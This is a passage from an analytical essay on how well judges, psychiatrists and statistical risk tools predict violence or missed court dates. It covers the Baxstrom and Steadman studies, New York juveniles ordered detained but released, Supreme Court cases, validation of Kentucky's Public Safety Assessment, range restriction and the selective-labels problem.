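Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza also built a score, from 0 to 15, out of each patient's juvenile record, earlier incarcerations, violent convictions and most recent offense. The PSA uses much the same kinds of facts. Steadman and Cocozza then combined the score with age. Of 98 patients released into the community, 36 were under 50 and scored 5 or more. Of those 36, 11 were later violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. This combination of age and score had a PPV of 31% and an LR of about 2.6.

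Pretrial validation lacks this kind of measurement. The likelihood ratio is within Pollanen's range for current tools, but it is probably too high because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing which patients were arrested. It is also based on only 14 violent patients.

The 98 had also been selected a second time, when civil hospitals decided to discharge them. This matters less than it might, because Steadman found that patients with a recorded assault were discharged almost as often as the others. Discharge depended more on whether someone outside still took an interest in the patient.

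### Defendants found incompetent to stand trial

A second study was closer to the pretrial setting. From September 1971, New York required two psychiatrists to tell the court whether a felony defendant who was too mentally ill to stand trial was also dangerous. Steadman thought the legal definition of dangerousness was circular because it in effect defined a dangerous person as one who endangered others. The psychiatrists called about 60% of the defendants dangerous, and judges followed their recommendations about 90% of the time.

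Cocozza and Steadman followed 256 of these defendants for three years. The last two rows of the table cover only those who reached the community.

| Outcome | Called dangerous | Called not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assaulted someone during first hospital stay | 42% | 36% |
| Assaulted someone after transfer to a civil hospital | 8% | 0% |
| Readmitted to hospital for a violent act | 3% | 2% |
| Assaulted someone after readmission | 29% | 19% |
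| Rearrested for any crime | 49% | 54% |
| Rearrested for a violent crime | 14% (13 of 96) | 16% (11 of 70) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The LR in the last row is 0.93, so a psychiatrist's warning did not help predict violent arrests. With only 24 such arrests, the estimate is rough, but its 95% confidence interval, about 0.6 to 1.4, is entirely below 2, the bottom of Pollanen's range.

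Only 96 of the roughly 150 defendants in the "dangerous" group reached the community. If hospitals kept the most violent ones, the 14% arrest figure is too low. The rates for the first hospital stay don't have this problem, and the psychiatrists did slightly better on those, by six percentage points.

The reasons given for calling defendants dangerous may explain the poor result. Of the 149 reports that gave a psychiatric reason, 56% cited delusional or impaired thinking. Only 10% cited the defendant's earlier criminal history, which is most of the information a pretrial risk tool uses.

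### How far this carries to pretrial detention

The 967 patients differ from pretrial defendants in ways that mostly make them look safer. The men were 48 on average when they moved, and violence declines with age. Many had been dangerous enough to convict years earlier, so the 20% may reflect officials' failure to revise an old judgment more than the quality of the judgment itself. A bail judge decides about someone police arrested a day or two ago. Steadman warned that the group was not typical of patients then entering the system. The incompetent defendants, who were about 30 on average, are a better match, as are the New York juveniles who were released between 1981 and 1984 although judges had ordered them detained.

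Most of the 967 also went from one hospital to another. Nurses on a ward may prevent assaults that would happen outside, but they also record scuffles that police would never hear about. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of how many would have been violent if the state had released them into the community, and it can't be compared with the rearrest rates of released defendants.

It is also unclear whose prediction failed. Steadman later wrote that two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. But according to a footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion, every psychiatrist who testified in Baxstrom's case, including the hospital's own, saw no reason why he could not go to a civil hospital. Administrators kept him at Dannemora anyway. If many other cases were like his, the transfers tested administrators' caution more than psychiatrists' ability to predict who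 was dangerous.

No statistical tool was used in these detentions, so the findings bear mainly on human decision-makers. Pollanen's dilemma begins with the possibility that judges already identify dangerous defendants without a tool, but New York's officials and psychiatrists mostly did not identify dangerous people. This weakens the claim that detained people must be far more dangerous than released ones, but it also leaves more room for a tool to improve on human judgment.

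### Studies in which clinicians did better

In *Failure of Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerousness* (1976), Cocozza and Steadman argued that the evidence would probably prove beyond a reasonable doubt that psychiatrists cannot predict danger. That claim was too strong, because at least one study already suggested that they could.

Harry Kozol and colleagues worked at a Massachusetts center for dangerous offenders, most of them convicted of sex crimes. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each man, and the team interviewed his family, neighbors and employers to reconstruct his life. The team recommended 386 men for release, and 8% of them committed a serious assault within about five years. Courts released another 49 against the team's advice, and 35% of them did. The likelihood ratio for that advice is about 4.3, the same as Pollanen's figure for the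 COMPAS violence flag in Broward County.

Steadman objected that the two groups had been free for different lengths of time. The center had treated 82 of the 386 men for an average of 43 months before releasing them, which left them 5 to 11 months in which to reoffend. The center had also treated 18 of the 49 men in the other group, who had 18 to 24 months. Kozol's team did not report how long the remaining men in either group had been free.

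This is a serious flaw, but it probably does not explain the whole gap. Even if none of the 82 men reoffended, the rate among the other 304 would rise only to about 10%. The flaw could explain the rest only if those 304 also had much less time at liberty than the 49, and nobody knows whether they did. Kozol's data also don't show whether the men whom the team called dangerous and the courts kept locked up would have reoffended.

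In *Dangerousness Commitments* (1996), Zeiss, Tanke and colleagues reported a similar gap at a veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California. Over four years, staff had sought 180-day commitments for dangerousness for 31 patients. The researchers matched each with a patient whom staff had held for 14 days as dangerous but had not tried to keep longer. During follow-up periods of one to five years, 61% of the first group and 26% of the second assaulted someone.

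It is unclear where these assaults took place. The researchers combined hospital records with state criminal histories and did not report the two separately, so the 61% could consist largely of incidents on a ward. The 180-day group's initial stay was also longer, about 150 days against 54, which gave staff more time to observe and report assaults. But the two groups had similar assault rates in the first year, which included that extra time, and differed only later. Zeiss and colleagues suggest that the long stay temporarily reduced violence. Later readmissions could still have inflated the count, although the number of readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups.

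The gap also came almost entirely from minority patients. Among them, 15 of 18 in the 180-day group and 2 of 9 in the comparison group assaulted someone. Among white patients, the figures were 4 of 13 and 6 of 22. The researchers could not explain this, but they suggest that staff may have documented minority patients' assaults more thoroughly, which would resemble the over-policing problem that Pollanen describes.

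### What Steadman concluded later

In a lecture published as *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, Steadman (2000) stood by his finding that psychiatrists had over-predicted danger among the 967 patients by about four to one, but he no longer considered the matter closed. He thought clinicians' accuracy was limited but might improve for particular groups of patients over set periods and in set places. He also thought that asking whether someone was dangerous, yes or no, had been a mistake, and that researchers were right to replace that question with a probability that could change over time.

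In *Assessing the Risk of Violence* (2000), a reply to the lecture, Mossman argued that the early studies understated clinicians' predictive skill because they counted wrong predictions without allowing for how rare violence was. He recalculated the results of four long-term studies as AUCs. The AUC was 0.48, no better than chance, for predictions about the incompetent defendants, and 0.76 for those about Kozol's patients. The average was 0.67, about what the PSA achieves for violence. He added that simple statistical formulas usually beat clinical judgment at this task, so a tool would not necessarily fail as New York's psychiatrists did. But he doubted that either method was accurate enough to change how a clinician should treat most patients.

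Steadman was more hopeful. His group had built a classification tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next, from data on 939 psychiatric patients. It classed 73% of them as either high or low risk. Within 20 weeks, 45% of the high-risk patients and 5% of the low-risk patients were violent. Mossman replied that the group had almost certainly overstated the tree's accuracy by testing it on the same patients they used to build it. Steadman hoped that hospitals would use the tree to decide whom to discharge, but his group had built it only from patients hospitals had already discharged.

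## New York juveniles ordered detained but released, 1981 to 1984

In the early 1980s New York had a second unplanned release, this time of juveniles awaiting trial. Family Court judges had ordered them detained as likely to commit a crime, and a federal court made the city release them. These juveniles resemble today's pretrial defendants much more than the Baxstrom patients did.

### How judges decided

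The Family Court handled children aged 7 to 15. Its judges could detain a juvenile before trial if he would probably miss court, or if there was a "serious risk" that he would commit a crime before his next court date. The law did not specify how likely the crime had to be, and any crime counted, even a petty one. Detention lasted at most 17 days for a juvenile accused of a serious crime and 6 days for others.

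Judge Robert Carter of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described the hearings in *United States ex rel. Martin v. Strasburg* (1981). A Family Court judge heard about 30 cases a day, spending 5 to 15 minutes on each. A probation officer interviewed the juvenile beforehand and recommended release or detention, but a different officer read the recommendation aloud. The juvenile usually met his lawyer when the case was called, and nobody testified under oath. Each judge applied his own criteria. Judge Cesar Quinones testified that he considered the seriousness of the charge, whether anyone was hurt, and whether the offense happened in the early morning, which he took as a sign of poor supervision at home.

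In the case that gave the lawsuit its name, police arrested 14-year-old Gregory Martin for hitting another youth with a loaded gun and stealing his jacket and sneakers. He had no record. The judge detained him because of the gun, the late hour and the false address he gave police. In other cases, a mother told the judge her son was beyond her control, or a boy's parents did not come to court. The PSA would count only the violent charge among these facts.

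### The order to release

Carter ruled in April 1981 that detaining juveniles to prevent crime was unconstitutional. He relied partly on Leslie Wilkins, a professor of criminal justice, who testified that a judge's guess about a juvenile's future crimes would be only about 4% better than chance. Carter ordered the release of everyone held under the "serious risk" rule. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Martin v. Strasburg* (1982), the order also covered any juvenile detained under the rule before the litigation ended.

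Until the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Carter's decision in 1984, Family Court judges could still issue these detention orders, but the city had to free the juveniles within hours. So for three years, researchers could observe what happened to juveniles whom a judge had tried to detain.

Carter's order still let judges detain juveniles who would probably miss court, so a judge who was very worried about a juvenile could hold him by making that finding. If judges did this in the most alarming cases, the released juveniles were less dangerous than those whom judges normally detained. The group also excluded older juveniles accused of the most serious crimes, such as murder and rape, because adult courts handled their cases.

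### What the juveniles did in 90 days

Fagan and Guggenheim (1996), in *Preventive Detention and the Judicial Prediction of Dangerousness for Juveniles*, treated the period as a natural experiment. They identified 74 juveniles whom judges had ordered detained as dangerous but the city had released, and analyzed 69. They compared these with 64 similar juveniles whom judges had not ordered detained. Guggenheim had argued the juveniles' side in the Supreme Court, so he was not a neutral observer.

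| Within 90 days | Judge ordered detention (69) | Judge did not (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested for any crime | over 40% (at least 28) | 15.6% (10) |
| Rearrested for a violent crime | 18.8% (13) | 7.8% (5) |

The percentages are Fagan and Guggenheim's, and the counts are calculated from them. The five juveniles missing from the first group make little difference. The rate for all 74 would be 17.6% if none of the five had a violent rearrest and 24.3% if all of them did.

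The gap in rearrests of any kind is too large to attribute to chance. A chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that if the two groups had the same risk, a gap at least this wide would appear in about two of every thousand such studies.

The evidence on violence is weaker. The same test comparing 13 of 69 with 5 of 64 gives a chi-square of 3.45 and a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A common correction for small samples raises the p-value to 0.11. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 22.

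If the overall count includes the violent rearrests, a single test on three outcomes (no rearrest, nonviolent rearrest, violent rearrest) would give a chi-square of 10.2 and a p-value of 0.006. This result would look much stronger, but it would combine the uncertain difference in violent rearrests with the clear difference in nonviolent ones, so it could not show that judges had foreseen violence in particular.

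Fagan and Guggenheim likewise concluded that judges predicted pretrial crime in general fairly efficiently but violence unreliably. They thought detention appeared unjustified because it also prevented few crimes and led to worse case outcomes and heavier sanctions.

### Risk that a matched comparison misses

Juveniles whom judges wanted to detain were 2.6 times as likely to be rearrested as the juveniles matched to them on their records, and 2.4 times as likely to be rearrested for violence. Matching on records misses this difference because it treats the matched juveniles as equally risky, much as a risk tool gives the same score to everyone with the same record.

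The 69 juveniles therefore provide data on a probability that court records normally lack, P(Y = 1 | X, R = 0). Anyone who checked a tool only on the comparison group would have estimated the risk of these juveniles at less than half its observed level.

The more juveniles judges detained, the more this would distort the average for all juveniles. In 1977, New York's Family Courts disposed of 18,447 delinquency cases and ordered detention, on either ground, in 3,546 (19%). If judges detained a fifth of the juveniles with records like these, the true rate of violent rearrest would be about 10% (0.8 × 7.8% + 0.2 × 18.8%). If they detained half, it would be about 13%, but a validation study would report 7.8% in both cases.

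The judges had probably noticed something real, but a tool might have been able to use it too. Matching on a few facts leaves out others in the file. Several judges in Carter's case histories cited pending charges or earlier court contacts, which a more detailed tool could count. Some of the gap may therefore come from imperfect matching, and the rest from what judges saw or heard in court, such as a parent's remark.

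The groups' charges are also unclear. Fagan and Guggenheim write that about one in three of the juveniles ordered detained faced a violent charge, but a scanned copy of their table gives 86.9%. The scanner may have misread a 3 as an 8, since 36.9% would fit the text. The possible counts don't show which figure is right. Of the 69 juveniles, 60 would be 86.96%, and no whole number would be 36.9%, but 24 out of 65 would be if the charge was missing for four of them. If the higher figure is right, most of these juveniles were already accused of violence, and a violent rearrest rate of 18.8% is less surprising.

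Rearrest is an imperfect measure too. Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. They may also watch some juveniles more closely, which could raise the rearrest rate of the group that judges wanted to detain and make the judges' predictions look more accurate than they were. Pollanen's Surveillance Ceiling concerns this problem. Quinones testified that the great majority of detained juveniles were Black or Puerto Rican.

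### The four in five without a violent rearrest

Of the 69 juveniles, 13 had a violent rearrest within 90 days, so the judges' detention orders had a positive predictive value of 19% for violence (95% confidence interval about 11% to 30%). The upper bound is well below the 50% that Pollanen uses as a reference point.

The likelihood ratio (LR) is harder to calculate here because the researchers chose the size of the comparison group. The odds of a violent rearrest were 13 to 56 among the juveniles ordered detained but released and 5 to 59 in the comparison group, a ratio of 2.7. Among juveniles with similar records, the LR of a detention order can't be higher than that ratio and would be close to it if such orders were rare. The judges' extra information was therefore at most about as predictive as a flag from a weak risk tool.

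Ninety days is also much longer than the detention would have lasted. If arrests came at a steady rate, about 9% of the 69 would have been rearrested within 17 days, and about 4% for violence. At that rate, the city would have had to detain about 26 such juveniles for 17 days to prevent one violent arrest. That number could be lower if juveniles were most likely to offend soon after the hearing.

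The same calculation weakens one of Carter's arguments. In his 34 case histories, 16 juveniles had been free for between 5 and more than 30 days before the hearing, with no evidence of a new crime, and the judges detained them anyway. Carter wrote that this made sense only if family courts were "sorcerers who can foretell future events." But even in a group with a 41% chance of rearrest over 90 days, about 92% would not be rearrested in the first two weeks. Going two weeks without a rearrest is therefore weak evidence of a juvenile's risk over three months, although it suggests that a few more days of release would usually be safe.

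### What the study means for the dilemma

New York's judges had no risk tool, so their orders show what judges can detect unaided, which is the issue in the first half of Pollanen's dilemma. The judges did detect some additional risk, since the juveniles they ordered detained had 2.4 times the risk of similar released juveniles. But four-fifths of those ordered detained had no violent rearrest within three months. The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases like this one.

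Pollanen's calculation against the tools would still hold with a ratio of that size. In a court that detains 30% of defendants, it would raise the overall base rate by about 42%, less than the doubling he already allows for. The real gap between detained and released defendants would probably be wider, because judges also detain people based on recorded facts, which matching controls for.

A tool could still have helped judges, despite their partial success. The 69 juveniles had a violent rearrest rate close to 20%. At a rate of 20%, half of those flagged by a tool with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 4 would be rearrested for a violent offense, so a judge might have used such a tool to pick out the juveniles most worth detaining and release the rest. Nobody has shown that a tool would have had an LR of 4 among these juveniles, and with only 13 violent rearrests, the LR would be hard to measure.

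### The Supreme Court on predicting crime

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the justices had no outcome data on the juveniles whom Carter's order had freed. The appeals court had agreed with Carter based on indirect evidence. Because most detained juveniles had their cases dismissed or went home after trial, it inferred that they had not needed detention. In effect, it substituted a later judge's decision for the missing outcome.

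This was weak evidence. Some juveniles were released because there was little evidence against them, which is little indication of how they would behave later. Judge Quinones acknowledged that others were released because the judge in their case thought the time they had served was punishment enough. The statistics also combined juveniles detained as dangerous with those detained as likely to miss court, and the juveniles' lawyers had chosen the 34 case histories.

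In *Schall v. Martin* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the New York law six to three. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, rejected the claim that judges could not predict crime with any accuracy. He wrote that, from a legal point of view, there was "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct." He added that courts and parole boards make such predictions in many other decisions, and that the Court had already rejected similar sociological evidence in *Jurek v. Texas*, a death penalty case.

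Rehnquist's argument shows that the law depends on predictions, but many of the decisions he cited, like detention, prevent anyone from observing whether the prediction was right. A prisoner denied parole as dangerous, for example, has no chance to show that he would have behaved well outside. A long history of such predictions therefore doesn't show that they were accurate.

Three years later, in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court extended its approval to adults in federal court by upholding the Bail Reform Act. It repeated Rehnquist's sentence but left out the words "from a legal point of view." The defendants were Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, an alleged captain.

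The majority in *Salerno* emphasized that the federal law was much narrower than New York's. It applied only to people arrested for serious crimes, and defendants could have a lawyer, testify and cross-examine witnesses. The government had to prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, and the judge had to give written reasons that a higher court could review. These rules should give a judge better information than a Family Court judge had after ten minutes, but they do not show how often the judge is right. The Court did not need to know that, because the defendants had challenged the law as a whole, so the procedures only had to be adequate for detaining at least some people.

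Cafaro was also released despite a federal finding that he was dangerous. Justice Marshall's dissent reported that he began working covertly for the government in October 1986. Prosecutors, who had argued that no release conditions could make him safe, then agreed to let him out on a $1 million bond.

### Predictions that detention protects from refutation

Marshall had also dissented in *Schall*, where he complained that detention makes these predictions impossible to refute. The majority had suggested that a wrongly detained juvenile could challenge the detention. Marshall replied that no juvenile could prove he would have obeyed the law if released. Steadman made the same point about patients in maximum security.

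Marshall noted from Carter's findings that Family Court judges did not receive information about what juveniles did after their cases, so they had no way to improve their standards. Without that information, judges could not tell whether they were detaining too many juveniles.

Marshall thought the evidence that judges could not identify future offenders was overwhelming, citing Cocozza and Steadman's work on psychiatrists among other sources. The results from the released juveniles suggest that he and Wilkins were too pessimistic about judges. If judges had been guessing, juveniles with similar records should have had about the same rearrest rate whether or not a judge wanted to detain them. But the results support Marshall's other argument, that detention only occasionally prevented a violent crime.

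The study answers the complaint for the group but not for any one juvenile. Most juveniles with a 19% risk of violent rearrest will not have one, so a single juvenile's clean record after release would not show that the judge had misjudged him. Only the rate among many such juveniles can show that, and only if the judge has committed to a number. "Serious risk" had no number attached, so a Family Court judge could cite the 41% rearrest rate as proof of a serious risk of crime, while a critic could cite the 81% without a violent rearrest as proof that the juveniles were not dangerous.

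A risk tool improves on this in one respect, because it gives a definite probability of a defined outcome over a set period, which a court can check against the defendants it releases. For those it detains, the court can't check the probability any more than it could check the judge's opinion. Koepke and Robinson warn in *Danger Ahead* that the tools could still make vague ideas of dangerousness look scientifically objective and entrench the Supreme Court's approval of preventive detention.

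## How validation studies treat defendants who were never released

Researchers faced the problem of missing outcomes for detained adults before most courts used risk tools. Congress authorized preventive detention in Washington, D.C., in 1970. In *Preventive Detention* (1971), Angel and colleagues used Boston court records to study how much crime people commit while awaiting trial on serious charges, and whether the Washington law's criteria would have identified the people responsible. They had to exclude 213 defendants who were never released before trial.

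*Preventive Detention in the United States* (Peter, 1989) reports that 5.2% of Boston defendants facing a violent charge were arrested for another violent crime while on release. A court that detained the whole group would therefore hold about 18 people who would not have been rearrested for violence for each one who would (Peter's figure is 19).

That ratio leaves out the 213 defendants who were never released. If they had been released and had the same 5.2% risk, about 11 would have been arrested for a violent crime. At 19%, the rate among the New York juveniles whom judges tried to detain, about 40 would have been arrested for one, or roughly one for every four who would not.

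The 213 may not have been especially dangerous. According to Peter, Washington's prosecutors asked for preventive detention in only 20 of about 6,000 felony cases during the law's first six months, and the law kept only four people in jail until trial. Prosecutors hardly needed it, because a judge could set bail higher than a robber could pay. So jails at the time held some people because judges thought they were dangerous and others only because they were poor.

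Peter also cites figures on two Washington judges. Judge Halleck detained 51% of his defendants, and 8% of those he released were rearrested. Judge Alexander detained 20%, and 9% of those released were rearrested. If the judges saw similar defendants and Alexander released everyone Halleck would have, the defendants whom only Alexander would have released had a rearrest rate of about 11%, not much higher than the 8% for the rest. But nobody checked that the two judges' defendants were similar, and the figures don't show how many of the 20% whom both would have detained would have been rearrested if released.

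### The Kentucky validation of the Public Safety Assessment

Modern validation studies are far larger, but most still exclude defendants who were never released. *The Public Safety Assessment*, by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, is one example. It examines the PSA in Kentucky. In July 2013, Kentucky became the first place to use the tool, and the study covers adults booked into jail from then until the end of 2014. The Arnold foundation supplied the data, and the tool's developers had already coded the risk factors.

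The researchers counted a case as detained if the file had no release date or if the release came after the case ended. They counted all others as released, which gave 164,597 released cases (68.5%) and 75,662 detained ones. The rule is crude. If a clerk forgot to enter a release date, a released defendant would be counted as detained. Someone who spent three months in jail and a week at home would be counted as released, despite having hardly any time to miss court or be arrested.

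| Outcome before trial | Released cases with the outcome | Base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 24,293 | 14.8% | 0.646 |
| Any new arrest | 17,512 | 10.6% | 0.650 |
| New violent arrest | 1,826 | 1.1% | 0.664 |

DeMichele and colleagues call these AUCs "good", using a scale that gives that label to anything from 0.64 to 0.70. The scale comes from a review of criminal justice tools, so it compares the PSA with other such tools. It does not show whether the PSA is accurate enough to justify detaining someone.

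Among released defendants, 3.0% of those with the violence flag had a violent arrest, compared with 1.0% of the others. By these figures, about 10,800 released cases were flagged, including 18% of those with a violent arrest and 6.4% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.8, near the bottom of Pollanen's range. Because so few released defendants had a violent arrest, 97 of every 100 flags were wrong.

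None of these calculations include the detained cases. The dataset contained their risk factors, but the published tables describe only released defendants, so a reader can't tell how many of the 75,662 detained cases were flagged. DeMichele and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that their study, like other pretrial research, covers only released people, and they call for research on who the detained are. Their other cautions mostly concern Kentucky, which is small, rural and whiter than the country as a whole.

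The bounds on the flag's PPV depend on the missing count. If Kentucky detained as many flagged defendants as it released, the true PPV could be anywhere from 1.5% to 51.5%. The base rate for violence could be anywhere from 0.8% to 32%. A more realistic guess is that detained defendants had five times the risk of released ones, which would make the base rate 2.5%.

Kentucky's judges also had the scores when they made their decisions, so the 3.0% probably understates the risk of flagged defendants in general. (Whether seeing the score improves judges' decisions is a separate question, which a randomized trial in Wisconsin addressed.)

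The missing outcomes also complicate the study's findings on race. The missed-court scale had an AUC of 0.655 for white defendants and 0.612 for Black defendants. At the lowest score, 6.7% of white and 11.4% of Black defendants missed court. The tool may work less well for Black defendants. But if judges detained a larger share of high-scoring Black defendants than of high-scoring white ones, that alone could have lowered the AUC for Black defendants. The study doesn't report detention rates by race, so we can't separate the two explanations.

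### Range restriction

When judges detain high scorers, those people are missing from the sample, which lowers the measured AUC. This effect is called range restriction. Suppose a tool sorts 1,000 defendants into three levels, and judges detain 100 people at random from the medium level and 150 at random from the high level.

| Level | All defendants | Would miss court | Released | Released who miss court |
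|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |
| Medium | 300 | 60 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| High | 200 | 80 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The tool's AUC is 0.69 for all defendants but 0.64 for released ones, although the share who miss court at each risk level is the same in both groups. The AUC comes from comparing pairs of people, and with most high scorers detained, a larger share of the remaining pairs have similar scores. If the judges detained everyone at the high level, the AUC would be 0.60.

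The PPV can fall too. After the detentions, the high level still has a PPV of 40%, but the PPV of a flag covering both the medium and high levels drops from 28% to 24% because medium scorers make up more of the flagged group.

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem in admission and hiring tests. A college can compare entrance scores with grades only for the students it admitted, and an employer can check a hiring test only on the people it hired. Since these people nearly all scored well, differences in their scores predict little. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been among all applicants:

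corrected r = (r × u) / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. If r is 0.30 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.43.

The formula assumes that scores relate to grades in the same way for rejected applicants as for admitted ones. That is reasonable if the college admitted people on their scores alone. In a bail court, the same assumption means that U, what the judge knows beyond the record, does not matter.

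DeMichele and colleagues took their statistical test for racial bias from this same testing literature but did not correct for range restriction. No one else who validated a pretrial tool had done so either, according to Evan Lowder and David Wilson of George Mason University, who published a study of the problem in 2021.

### What a simulation can measure

Palo Alto University's *Validation of Pretrial Risk Assessments Used in Practice* summarizes Lowder and Wilson's study. Starting with data on 1,030 defendants from a local validation, they simulated cases in which they knew the tool's true correlation with misconduct. They then removed defendants at various detention rates and measured how far the correlation and the AUC fell.

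At the detention rates in the original data, the estimates fell by at most 16%, and only the correlation for risk levels (low, moderate, high) fell that much. The loss was small when judges detained no more than 20% of moderate-risk and 40% of high-risk defendants, but became serious when they detained more than 40% of moderate-risk and 60% of high-risk defendants. Across all the simulated conditions, with a true correlation of 0.40, the correlation for risk levels fell by 8% to 39%.

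The 16% figure is reassuring only for courts that release most defendants. Lowder and Wilson put release rates across the country at between 50% and nearly 90%, and they warn that courts near the bottom of that range could wrongly conclude that a tool doesn't work.

They also report that the AUC for risk levels fell by 1% to 20%. These percentages understate the loss, because only the part of an AUC above 0.5 measures accuracy. In the example above, the AUC falls by 7%, but the part above 0.5 falls by a quarter.

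The simulation shows that the absence of high scorers alone shouldn't make a good tool look useless in a court with a high release rate. If anything, this kind of error supports the tools' defenders, because it makes published AUCs a little too low.

Lowder and Wilson's study can't show how a judge's unrecorded information affects the estimates. They included a variable, z, for everything besides the score that influences a judge, from the type of charge to the judge's attitude toward the tool. They assumed that z was two-thirds as strongly correlated with misconduct as the score was, and found larger losses when z affected detention. But real judges may know much more or much less about a defendant's risk than this assumption implies.

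Unrecorded information can even make a tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose that the judges in the example also detain 40 low scorers because of something they hear in court, and that 30 of the 40 would have missed court. The low scorers who are still released rarely miss court, so the AUC among released defendants rises to 0.74, although the true figure is still 0.69. Correcting for range restriction would then push the estimate further above the true figure.

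### How current studies handle the gap

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI and judicial decisions, including the main reviews of validation studies. They conclude that field studies rarely discuss distortions such as sampling bias, and that few report calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match observed rates. Their search was not exhaustive, so "rarely" reflects their judgment rather than a count. They discuss selective labels mainly when covering studies that compare tools with judges, where the problem is most obvious.

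Some of those studies fill in the missing outcomes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac did this in a study of a Virginia sentencing tool, assigning each detained person the reoffending rate of released people with the same score. This method makes the same assumption as the range restriction formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the study among those that acknowledge the problem as a limitation without solving it.

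In *COMBO and COMMA*, Webb and Wells (2025) present a more ambitious method and apply it to pretrial data from Prince William County, Virginia. They treat a defendant's true outcome as hidden. The tool's recommendation is one imperfect measure of it, and the judge's decision, which follows or overrides the recommendation, is another. Their software estimates how often each measure is wrong without needing cases where the true outcome is known.

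This approach relies on the strong assumption that judges and tools do better than chance. The model fits the data equally well with the labels "would fail" and "would not fail" swapped, so the software uses the labeling that makes the measures look more accurate. But the New York psychiatrists who assessed incompetent defendants did no better than chance at predicting violent arrests, so the labeling could be wrong for decision-makers like them.

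### Zombie predictions

The methods described so far all assume that a released defendant's risk today is the same as when the data were collected. Koepke and Robinson dispute this assumption. They call forecasts based on data from before bail reform "zombie predictions" because the tool predicts failures that the reform now prevents.

In a New York City experiment, simple text message reminders cut missed court dates by 21%, and more informative ones cut them by 26%. A tool built on data from before the reminders estimates how likely a defendant is to come to court without one.

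Ending money bail could lower risk, because time in jail may lead to later crime. Koepke and Robinson cite an estimate that if Harris County, Texas, had released everyone given the lowest bail, $500, between 2008 and 2013, 40,000 more defendants would have gone free, and they would have committed about 1,600 fewer felonies.

Their strongest evidence comes from Colorado, whose tool dates from 2012, a year before the state reformed its bail law. The developers projected that 49% of defendants in the highest risk category would miss court. The actual share was 20% in Denver in 2013, 23% there in 2014, and 15% in Mesa.

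Reform is not the only possible cause. Reminders would probably help people in every category, but the lowest category did about as well as projected, or slightly worse. A tool fitted too closely to a small sample also typically produces accurate forecasts for the lowest categories and exaggerated ones for the highest.

For the PSA, Koepke and Robinson used training documents released under public records laws. The developers projected that 40% of defendants with the top missed-court score would miss court, and the later validation found that 30% did. The rates for new arrests were closer, with 55% projected and 52% observed. But the Kentucky figures are much further from the same projections.

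| PSA score | Missed court, projected | Missed court, Kentucky | New arrest, projected | New arrest, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7.5% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 15% | 9.7% | 15% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 20% | 13.9% | 23% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 19.8% | 30% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 35% | 26.5% | 48% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 40% | 32.1% | 55% | 26.3% |

At every score, Kentucky's rate of new arrests was at most half the projected rate. This partly fits the zombie argument, since Kentucky banned commercial bail bonds and set up statewide pretrial services in 1976, long before most of the places in the development data did. But those places also differed from Kentucky in policing and perhaps in how long cases lasted, and a shorter wait for trial leaves less time for a new arrest.

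Defenders of the tools can reply that these errors affect the estimated level of risk, not the ranking of defendants. In Kentucky the failure rate still rises with every step in the score. If a reform cut everyone's risk by the same proportion, the tool would rank defendants about as well as before, and a court could correct the percentages with recent local data. Koepke and Robinson recommend this correction and say they don't object to prediction as such. Local checks have since become more common, and Advancing Pretrial's *Selected Research Articles* lists one from Fulton County, Georgia.

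A second reply is that reform also changes who is released. Suppose that under the old rules judges released half of the defendants with a given score, who had a 10% risk of missing court, and detained the other half, who had a 20% risk. Court reminders then cut everyone's risk by a quarter, and the court starts releasing all of them. The rate among released defendants becomes 11.25%, slightly higher than the 10% the tool predicted, even though each defendant is now less likely to miss court. The old data overstate risk because they predate the reminders, but they also understate it because they leave out the people the court used to detain.

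Kentucky may be an example of this. In research that DeMichele and colleagues cite, Stevenson found that the jail population fell after the state adopted the PSA and later rose again, while missed court dates and new arrests increased slightly. Judges may have released riskier people, or conditions in the state may have changed for other reasons. Telling which would require knowing how the newly released defendants would have behaved if released under the old rules, when they were instead kept in jail.

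## The New York City bail algorithm and the comparison of lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others, but validation studies don't take this into account. Defendants released by a lenient judge can supply some of the outcomes that are missing for defendants detained by a stricter one. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used these differences between judges to test whether an algorithm could have decided whom to detain better than New York City's judges did.

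### The cases and the prediction

The data covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013 and included 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide on release. The team set aside 203,338 of them for a final check and analyzed the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of defendants. The rest stayed in jail, many because they could not pay bail.

New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the team trained the algorithm to predict missed court dates. Of the released defendants, 15.2% missed court, 25.8% were rearrested for any offense and 3.7% were rearrested for a violent crime. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missed court dates, its main outcome, so its headline reductions in crime are reductions in missed court dates.

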